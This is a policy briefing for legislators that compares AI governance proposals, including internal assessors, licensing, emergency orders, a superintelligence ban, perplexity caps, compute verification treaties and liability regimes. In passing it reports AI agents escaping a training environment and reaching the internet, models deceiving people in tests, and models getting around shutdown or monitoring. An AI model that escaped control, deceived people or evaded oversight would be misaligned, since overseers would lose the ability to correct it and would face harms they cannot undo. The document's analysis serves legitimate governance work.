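A company's draft bill is worth reading because the company knows which duties are workable, and a small office may have no other text when it needs one. An aide should compare the draft with a bill that the company did not write and mark every decision that the company's version takes away from the government. In Anthropic's draft, these include who qualifies as an evaluator, what counts as safe and when a model must stop. The legislator can then ask Anthropic to defend each change and decide which of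 the draft's good provisions to copy.

### Assessors inside the companies

Some developers have given outsiders access without waiting for a law to require it. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff members of the evaluator METR access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

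In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

These arrangements are better than short visits. The outside investigators of the July attack had six days and a fixed list of questions. An assessor already working at OpenAI in May might have heard that agents were reaching the internet and asked why.

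Assessors invited by an AI company are less independent than bank examiners. Bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't dismiss them, whereas an AI company can presumably stop inviting its assessors. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called truly independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and argued that only legislation could require them everywhere.

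A law could also give an official the power to settle disputes about redactions. Under the July text of FRONTIER, Commerce could read a verifier's full report and decide whether the company had removed too much from the public version. Today's reports are voluntary, and a reader who objects to a redaction has no official to appeal to.

### A failed test a week before release

Suppose that each proposal is fully in force and a very large developer plans to release a model next Monday. This Monday, its biologists find that the model can coach a novice through growing a dangerous virus, including steps that no public source explains. The safeguards stop most such requests, but not all. Managers think a better filter could be ready by the weekend.

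Under the White House accord, the company's auditor will learn of the result only if the auditor's contract gives it access to the test records. The auditor can urge the managers to wait, and officials can press them too. A company that wants government contracts may well agree to wait. If the company releases the model anyway, no court can enforce the accord, though California could still sue if the release broke the company's own framework.

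The July text of FRONTIER offers more ways to intervene but leaves little time to use them. The 72-hour reporting rule covers critical safety incidents, and a failed test doesn't count as one because nobody has stolen the model, lost control of it or suffered harm. If the company's framework forbids the release, releasing the model anyway could cost up to $1 million a day, which a company of this size could easily afford. If the framework allows a release with safeguards, the outcome depends on the verifier.

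The verifier can ask for any relevant record, but it may not know that a record exists. Suppose it finds out on Tuesday. If it decides only that its last favorable report is out of date, it has seven days to tell Commerce, and the model may be on sale by then. If it decides on Wednesday that a catastrophe may be imminent, it must tell the Secretary by Saturday, and the Secretary could serve a provisional order on Sunday. The order could let the company release the model as soon as the new filter passes a stated test.

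A one-sentence amendment would remove much of this uncertainty. FRONTIER already requires each framework to identify the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous. The amendment could require a company to tell both its verifier and Commerce within 24 hours of a model crossing one.

Under MONITOR's licence, the time pressure falls on the company, because it may not release the model until the government approves. Officials can wait for the new filter and for a verification organization's opinion of it. The danger is needless delay. The filter might work perfectly by Saturday, but the model could still wait for weeks because no official wants to sign the approval.

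Under SAFE, government evaluators would probably have found the problem earlier, because they test models before the company's own staff start using them. The model would have to meet the government's safety standard, and the Secretary could block it if it did not. During the first 18 months, however, most of this system would not apply, and the Secretary would have to rely on emergency powers.

Testing before internal use would also cover models that companies never release, such as the one behind most of the July attack. FRONTIER's verifiers would also have to look at internal use, and a legislator who prefers licensing should make sure the licence covers internal use.

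### Who pays the examiners, and who is qualified

An auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed in advance. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

Supporters of FRONTIER reply that a verifier risks losing more than a client's business. Under the July text, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the company failed to make. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, as wanting a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes".

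That accountability is limited because the same text protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The threat of losing a license would therefore be almost the only check on verifiers, and Commerce might hesitate to revoke one if only two or three verifiers existed. A legislator could reduce the conflict of interest by having developers pay into a common fund and letting Commerce choose each company's verifier. New York already charges large developers for the office that oversees them.

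There may be too few qualified people for any of these plans. METR is part of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements, which suggests the field is small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed federal framework, warns that compulsory testing will be effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a private industry built from nothing.

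This is a good argument for starting with SAFE's government evaluators and licensing private ones as they become available. That approach depends on Congress paying salaries that can attract people whom the AI companies also want to hire. FRONTIER would let verifiers subcontract specialized work and would require an annual report to Congress on whether there were enough verifiers. Those provisions would help, but reporting a shortage would not train more specialists, such as biologists.

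### Open-weight models, small firms and political misuse

Licensing could restrict open-weight models more than others. Users can remove their safeguards, so a cautious official might never approve a release. Researchers and small companies would then lose models they can study and adapt without anyone's permission.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released. An emergency order under FRONTIER would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly works with them to evade it. It would not bind others who had already downloaded the model, and a foreign developer with no American business could ignore it. A check before release therefore matters more for open-weight models than for any others. The fairest check is probably to approve a model if tests show that it can't do serious harm with its safeguards removed. Developers would then know in advance what they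 had to show.

Large firms may also gain from rules that only they can afford to follow. OpenAI supported licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and a company that already leads the market has an interest in making entry harder. FRONTIER's sponsors tried to address this by placing the heavier duties only on companies that spend more on AI. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says this lets smaller innovators build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape". A start-up that has spent $900 million on AI in three years would owe reports but no audits. But a smaller firm could one day train a dangerous model cheaply, and no verifier would look at it.

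The most serious worry is that officials would use a licence to punish a company they dislike. Dean Ball has warned that industries threatened by AI would use such a power for their own ends, and a president could do the same. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models. A federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, though an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation. Hashim thinks Anthropic drafted its bill to protect itself from a capricious government, which would explain why the bill relies so heavily on judges.

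An emergency order is harder to abuse than a licence, because the government has to state its reasons and the order expires. An official who controls licences can do great damage by leaving applications unanswered. A licensing law should therefore set a deadline for each decision and require written reasons for a refusal.

Emergency orders also need a better check. Anthropic's draft would require the government to win in court before it could stop a model, which could take too long if the danger is real. FRONTIER would let a provisional order stand for up to 45 days with almost no court review, which is long enough to ruin a product launch for political reasons. A legislator could let the order take effect at once but require a judge to examine the evidence within two weeks. The judge should also have to weigh the harm of lifting the order, since Anthropic's draft has no such requirement.

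## Limits on AI development, at home and between countries

Audits, licences and emergency orders deal with one model at a time. A legislator who thinks nobody could control a far more capable system may want to stop companies from building one, or at least slow them down. She could support a ban on superintelligence, a pause on frontier development, a cap on how fast capabilities grow, or limits on automated AI research. Any such rule needs something to measure, someone to enforce it and a way to end or relax it, and several current proposals leave one of these out.

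| Proposal | What officials would measure | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders-Casar bill) | Whether a system matches people at a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Nothing, because the ban is permanent |
| Pause on advanced AI (same bill) | Whether a company is developing an advanced model | The same department | Safety rules and a working review process |
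| Cap on growth (SAFE AI Act draft) | Growth in models' capabilities | CAISI | A decision by CAISI to relax the bound |
| Agreed limits (Altman and Brockman of OpenAI) | Perplexity, and whether people can still monitor the model | Nobody named | Proof of adequate safeguards, after which a higher limit applies |
| Limits on automated AI research | How much of the research AI does, and how closely people check it | A regulator, or evaluators inside the companies | Better ways to supervise the work |

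The main argument for all these limits is that people could not undo a loss of control. A government can lift an unnecessary pause on AI, but it cannot recall a system that has escaped. Developers also admit that their methods are unreliable. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that uncertainty about alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, means "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

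Delay can do irreversible harm too. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the November 2026 post in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed their limits, credits AI with helping to find treatments for diseases and defend against cyberattacks. If a pause holds up a cancer drug for three years, some patients will die waiting for it. A legislator therefore has to weigh a fairly certain loss against a much larger one whose probability experts disagree about.

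### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the most restrictive AI bill in Congress on September 23, 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal regulator has written safety rules.

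The regulator would be a cabinet department with a board of expert advisers. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting around a shutdown command. If a company built a superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise its destruction. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

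A person who broke or evaded the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves it. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to keep anyone else from building superintelligence.

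The bill's biggest problem is its definition of superintelligence. It would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. Merely matching human performance would be enough, although most people use "superintelligence" for something far beyond it. It is also unclear from the summary whether the standard is an average person or the best expert. If it is an average person, a prosecutor could argue that models already on sale qualify. The bill would also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That is much closer to what the sponsors fear, but it would be unsafe to test for this ability by letting a model try.

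Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, including the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Models have already deceived people in laboratory tests, so this clause, read strictly, could also cover existing products. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. An amendment could make the bill's scope clearer by specifying a human standard, such as the best specialists in most fields, and how much deception or help with weapons would trigger the ban.

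Supporters can answer that the July attacks and the test results since then justify a broad definition, because a narrow one encourages companies to build something just outside it. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who endorse the bill. The engineer, speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the present course. Both views deserve weight because the two risk their careers by stating them, but they don't show what most of their colleagues think.

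Even some groups that share the sponsors' concern have not endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

Another serious objection is that the ban would concentrate power. One department would see every company's plans, decide what each could build, and know more about dangerous models than anyone else in the country. If it allowed a few approved researchers to study banned systems to make them safe, that group would have the monopoly Dean Ball warned about. A legislator who supports the ban should ask for a rule that applies equally to the military and the intelligence agencies, and for reports to Congress from someone outside the department.

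### Who decides that a pause is over

A pause is easier to defend than a permanent ban because it gives researchers time without requiring lawmakers to decide what nobody may ever build. Its weak point is usually how it ends. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, development would resume once the new department had clear rules and a working review process. The department would answer to the president, so a president who wanted to speed up AI development could approve weak rules within weeks, while one who disliked the AI companies could leave the rules unfinished for years.

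A legislator could instead specify in the law how the pause ends. For example, it might expire after two years unless Congress renewed it, and end sooner if independent testers showed that they could reliably detect a model trying to evade its controls. Companies would then know what to work on. But with a fixed date, developers might use the two years to prepare a much larger model and begin training it on the day the pause ended.

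In March 2026 Sanders also introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. Inspectors can check whether construction has stopped much more easily than whether a model is superintelligent. However, companies could go on training models in their existing data centers and build new ones abroad. The moratorium would also restrict only computing power, not improvements in training methods.

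### Agreed limits on growth

The draft SAFE AI Act would slow AI progress without stopping it, by letting CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, set limits on the growth of capabilities. CAISI could tighten the limits after an accident and relax them when safeguards improved. The danger is that a small agency would control the speed of a very valuable industry, under constant pressure from the companies and the White House to allow faster progress. Congress could help by stating in the law what evidence would justify relaxing the limits.

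Altman and Brockman published their own version on November 30, 2026, two days before the SAFE draft. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

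They argue that the limits must be shared because a careful company would otherwise fall behind its competitors. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its training environment, and OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Their proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because a company that commits itself in public is easier to embarrass later, but it fairly describes what anyone could enforce today. Even a voluntary agreement may need legislators' help, since competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law.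 Congress could protect agreements that restrict only dangerous capabilities and that officials have read in advance.

### How perplexity works

OpenAI's preferred measure for the limits is perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A language model gives each possible next word a probability. Suppose that a test sentence has three words left, and that the model gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64. The cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. This means that its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model might give each correct word a probability of 1/2, for a product of 1/8 and a perplexity of 2.

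Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss. A perplexity of 4 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a perplexity of 2 about 0.69. Researchers measure this loss on text the model has not seen, after pretraining but before developers refine the model.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explained the choice in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a week before Altman and Brockman wrote. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that later techniques mainly put this intelligence to use. If he is right, a model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, shows how much raw ability the company has to work with.

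He also published OpenAI's own scores, which *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are roughly 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where a model would be about as unsure of the next piece of text as of a coin toss.

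A very small change in the score can accompany a very large change in what models can do, so regulators would have to set a limit to the second decimal place. They would also be guessing what models past that limit could do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

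Mowshowitz, the blogger known as Zvi, also points out that scores from different companies are hard to compare. Models process text in pieces that can be longer or shorter than a word, and each company divides the text differently. Suppose a model gives a two-word phrase a probability of 1/4. If it processes the phrase as one piece, its perplexity is 4. If it processes the phrase as two pieces and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, even though the whole phrase still has a probability of 1/4. A regulator could correct for this by measuring the score per letter on a fixed, secret set of texts.

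Despite these problems, some independent evaluators welcomed the idea. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, who called perplexity a natural thing to track and limit. A colleague of hers thought perplexity was a much better measure than computing power, because companies keep learning to train equally good models with less computing power.

### Kaplan's objections

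Kaplan answered on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's scores and offering to work with other companies on shared measures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技), gives his reasons.

The main weakness of loss as a measure of capability is that it does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for solving problems. Kaplan compared OpenAI's older models on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) gives those models' losses.

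| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was clearly more capable. Mowshowitz notices the same problem over a longer period. The losses of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed most of what the company did until the end of 2025. It would restrict OpenAI much more today, because its models' losses have fallen steeply in 2026.

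Kaplan also thinks that companies could cheat with almost no downside, by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. And if regulators limited only pre-training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies would invent better training methods while they waited, and capabilities could then jump when the limit rose.

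Open-weight models give a rough estimate of how much a cap would still achieve. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models with the same perplexity and found that newer ones had improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, so that two years of progress would take about four. Ivanov doubts the result would hold exactly under a real cap, because companies would be pushed to improve everything the cap didn't cover. A policymaker who wants time for safety research might still welcome a slowdown half that size.

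Pachocki and Kaplan work for competitors, and a legislator should expect each man's preferred measure to suit his own company. Despite their disagreement, both would measure more than loss. Pachocki wanted other measurements alongside it from the start, and Kaplan would add a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A law could require every frontier developer to send all four figures to CAISI in confidence, with enough detail for CAISI to recalculate them. Congress could pass it before anyone had agreed on a limit. Without it, CAISI would have to set its bounds from whatever numbers the companies chose to publish.

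### Limits on automated AI research

Some people who worry about the speed of AI development would rather limit its most likely cause, the use of AI to automate AI research. The resulting feedback loop could move faster than any regulator, and people might no longer understand how the newest models were developed. AI companies expect to hand more of their research over to AI soon. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports OpenAI's belief that AI may do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, "in tandem with our own researchers".

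The hard part is deciding what to forbid. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates the engineering behind a frontier model, such as writing code and overseeing the training, from the research that decides what to try. AI already writes most of the code at leading companies, so a law against AI-written code would stop their work. A law could more plausibly require a named person to approve every large training run and every change to a model's goals or safeguards, and require the company to keep records of experiments that AI systems started on their own.

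A rule like this places little burden on companies and keeps a human responsible, but it can become a formality. An engineer who has to approve 300 experiments a day will not read any of them carefully, and the outside investigators at OpenAI found that they could not check everything their own AI assistants wrote in six days. A stricter law could limit how much computing power AI-directed experiments may use, so that people could keep up with them. Companies would object, reasonably, that this slows safety research too, because much of that work now depends on the same assistants. Outsiders would also struggle to detect violations on a company's own computers, so the rule would need assessors who work inside the company every day.

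### Why a country might not want to stop alone

All these limits have the same weakness if only one country adopts them. Chinese developers are some months behind the American leaders. If American companies stopped for two years, the Chinese would probably overtake them, and Americans could download many of the Chinese models. The United States would have given up its lead and would still be exposed to an AI that escaped in another country. For this reason, some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, as Casar acknowledged to Roll Call.

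Company leaders have described the same problem. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too. In February, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. Neither man has to act on his promise until the condition is met, so these statements are only weak evidence of what either would do.

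The prospects for an agreement depend largely on whether the US and Chinese governments would rather stop together or win. If both would rather stop, mutual distrust is the main obstacle, and good inspections could remove it. If either would rather win, inspections would only help it see when the other had slowed down. President Trump said at the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and he opposes what he calls a globalist scheme to control AI, though leaders often talk this way before they negotiate.

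Supporters of restraint answer that nobody wins a race to build something nobody can control. They can also point out that a country six months ahead could spend three of those months on safety and still be ahead, although it would need good intelligence about its rivals to know how much time it had. A short American pause is therefore much easier to justify than a long one.

### Checking an agreement

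Governments could check compliance with a limit on large training runs because these runs need an enormous number of specialized chips. The United States and China might agree, for example, that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A company with 30,000 of them would reach the limit in about 97 days, while one with 1,000 would need nearly eight years. A company that wanted to break the limit secretly would therefore have to hide tens of thousands of chips for months, along with a power supply of around 40 megawatts, enough for some 30,000 homes.

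Inspectors would start with the most advanced chips. A few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all of them, so officials could number each chip and record every sale. Each country would then declare its large data centers. The other country would compare the list with satellite images and electricity records, and visit the sites to count the chips and examine the cables that connect them.

It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. A company could save copies of a model at regular points during training, and inspectors could rerun a randomly chosen stretch on a computer they trust and check whether the results match. Doing this might expose trade secrets or military work, so both sides would want equipment that shows whether the results match and reveals nothing else. Researchers have designs for such equipment, but no two governments have relied on them for anything so important.

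The limit would also weaken with time. If better methods allowed a company to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, 3,000 chips would be enough, and many buildings could house those. Companies are already making such gains, which is why Cotra's colleague preferred perplexity to counting computing power. The two countries would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict the research itself. Counting chips would not reveal prohibited research, so inspectors would depend on interviews, spies and employees willing to report their employers. Governments could use this as an excuse to watch scientists very closely, so the treaty should say what inspectors may not look at.

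### Chip export controls

The United States already restricts access to computing power abroad, mainly to stay ahead of China. Since October 2022, US companies have needed licenses to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The Commerce Department measures the chips' performance, enforces the rule and can change it at any time.

Chinese companies got around part of the export controls by renting the same chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that since November 19, 2026, anyone using advanced chips in a data center that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies has also needed a license. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases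 to double, to a year or more, if it completely loses access to chips rented abroad. That suggests the controls do slow Chinese companies.

Export controls on chips do nothing to slow American companies, so they reduce the risk only if those companies respond to a larger lead by being more careful. The controls could also support an international agreement. The United States could offer to relax them in return for inspections, and the officials who trace chips for export licenses would already know how to trace them for a treaty. But China has good reason to see the controls as an attempt to win the AI race. They also encourage China to make its own chips, which would never appear in an American register.

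Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would use exports differently. Their data center bill, described in *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, would deny advanced chips to any country without laws that protect people from AI, including from existential risks. An ally with no such law would lose access, and China could in principle qualify by passing one. This would give other countries a reason to regulate, but it would annoy many allies just when Washington needed their help.

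### What governments have proposed

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

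The G20 is a sensible place to try, because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus and its statements are not binding. Nothing on Burnham's list would limit what a company may develop. The compact would probably do most good by getting governments used to sharing incident reports, which inspectors would need later. A British MP could ask the government to add one real limit, such as a promise not to let AI systems train their successors without human approval. She could also ask why a domestic AI bill must wait for the international talks to end.

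That promise resembles a proposal in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which more than 200 prominent people signed. CeSIA, the French think tank, and other organizers launched it at the UN General Assembly. The *Call* asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a few things that AI must never do, and on ways to enforce the agreement. Its examples included putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons and building systems that copy or improve themselves without permission. A short list of forbidden acts is easier to negotiate than a definition of superintelligence, and rivals can accept it without deciding who is ahead. Britain plans to negotiate its much milder compact in 2027, so governments will almost certainly miss the *Call*'s deadline.

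*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a ten-year delay, is more ambitious. It is most useful on what happens if someone cheats, which the diplomatic proposals don't cover. Its answer is to put data centers in countries such as Mongolia and Canada, where the rival power could destroy them. This might deter cheating, but it assumes that governments would choose to put some of their most valuable property within an enemy's reach. The scenario is meant to show how an agreement might work, and its dates are not forecasts.

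### What smaller countries can add

An international agreement to limit AI development would need the cooperation of some smaller countries that control parts of the chip supply. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory that AI chips use. Dutch and South Korean legislators could require these companies to record where their products end up. The parliament of any country that hosts large data centers could require the owners to register them, report their power use and admit inspectors. Passing such a law now would give the government something to offer when talks begin.

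Smaller countries can also provide inspectors whom both sides of an agreement trust. Austria, for example, hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A neutral country could also fund research on ways to verify AI training without revealing secrets, which would cost far less than building a frontier model.

A legislator who fears that her country would suffer by acting alone could propose a law that would forbid training runs above a certain size once the United States, China and ten other countries had adopted the same limit. Until then, the law would not restrict developers in her country, but it would show larger governments that others were ready to join them.

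A policymaker who helps draft an AI treaty should require only a few countries to ratify it before it takes effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear test explosions is still not in force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. Its inspectors have started work anyway. They run over 300 monitoring stations and laboratories in 89 countries, many of them small, and this network has detected every nuclear test that North Korea has announced.

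## Liability, defences and the case for few new rules

A treaty takes years, and many legislators doubt that the danger justifies one. They can still make AI companies pay for the harm they cause, and prepare hospitals, laboratories and power grids for attacks. Both measures are worth taking even if a catastrophe is unlikely. Some opponents of new AI rules support both measures because companies stay free to build what they like.

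### Who pays when a model causes harm

Liability law lets a victim sue a company for compensation. Under negligence, the usual standard, she has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her loss. Under strict liability, she only has to show that the company's activity caused the loss, however careful the company was. American courts already apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

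If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI for negligence over the July attack, it could have pointed to the warning signs that OpenAI's staff missed in May. Without that evidence, a court would have had to decide how much care is reasonable in a kind of test that few companies have run. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not have had to prove that OpenAI was careless, but it would still have had to prove its losses and that the agents caused them.

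The Future of Life Institute's (2026) model bill for state legislatures would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from frontier models. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or an absence of human control. According to the institute's summary, they could bring class actions up to six years after discovering an injury, and developers could not force them into private arbitration. A developer could not use a contract to make its customers cover its losses. A state legislator could introduce this bill next session. It would cost the public little, because victims would bring most of the cases.

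Other proposals rely on product liability, under which the victim has to prove that a product was defective. A federal bill, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them under federal law. The bill would treat a business that uses another company's system as liable like a developer if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. Tsalidis (2026), in *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, offers states a similar bill with joint and several liability, so a victim could collect the full sum from any one of the responsible companies, which would then have to recover shares from the others.

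A draft Senate bill from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, combines several of these approaches. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, but the bill would also override state AI rules. A legislator who likes the liability clauses should check which of her state's rules would be overridden.

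Even under strict liability, a victim may be unable to prove what caused the harm. A hospital that loses its records to a hacker may never learn which model the hacker used, and if the hacker ran an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no record either. The European Union has updated its product liability rules to cover software, but *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that most claimants will still find it too hard to prove causation. This may be too pessimistic, since the new rules let a court presume causation in some technically complex cases. Member states must apply the rules from December 9, 2026, so there are no judgments under them yet.

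The hospital would also have no contract with the developer. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for such third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause, including through actions that nobody intended. Existing law handles such actions badly because many legal rules depend on what a person meant or could have foreseen. If an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the customer using it can say that she never asked it to, and the developer can say that it could not have predicted the break-in. It makes sense to hold the developer responsible, since it trained the model and can do the most to prevent it from happening again.

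Before supporting the clause, a legislator should have an aide check whether the victim must still prove carelessness and whether the clause covers models that only the company's staff use. The civil penalties that the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs has promised would not pay for the hospital's lost records, because a fine normally goes to the government.

### When the damage is larger than the company

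Liability makes companies careful only up to the amount they can pay. Suppose a developer could raise $100 billion by selling everything it owns. It plans to release a model with a 2 percent chance of helping someone start a pandemic, which would cost the world $10 trillion. (The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion.) The expected damages are 2 percent of $10 trillion, or $200 billion, twice what the company could pay.

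The company's own expected loss is much smaller, at $2 billion, because it has a 2 percent chance of losing $100 billion and going bankrupt in the pandemic. Suppose a better safeguard costs $5 billion and would halve the risk. It would reduce the world's expected damages by $100 billion, so it is clearly worth buying. But it would reduce the company's expected loss by only $1 billion, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it. Strict liability does not solve this problem, because a bankrupt company cannot pay more under one legal standard than under another. The AI Safety Book, a textbook, adds that some disasters could disrupt the legal system itself.

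A legislature could require developers to buy insurance. An insurer would charge careless companies more, and might inspect their safeguards before insuring them. If the developer in the example had to carry $10 billion of cover, the fair price for a 2 percent risk would be about $200 million, and the safeguard would halve it. The safeguard would then save the company about $1.1 billion, which is still less than its $5 billion cost.

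Insurers probably could not offer much more cover than that. They base prices on past losses, and there has never been an AI catastrophe. They also rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time, whereas a flaw in one popular model could harm thousands of businesses at once. Nuclear power has a similar problem. American reactor operators must buy $500 million of insurance for each site, and after a serious accident they would all contribute to a shared pool of roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who paid for anything beyond that. A similar pool for AI developers would give each company a reason to watch the others' safety practices, but taxpayers or victims would still bear most of the cost of a pandemic.

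Courts could also make companies pay extra for near misses. In a commentary on the debate over California's SB 1047, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that developers should face consequences for smaller harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely. The company would then pay while it still had the money. But a jury would have to estimate how close the company came to a disaster that did not happen.

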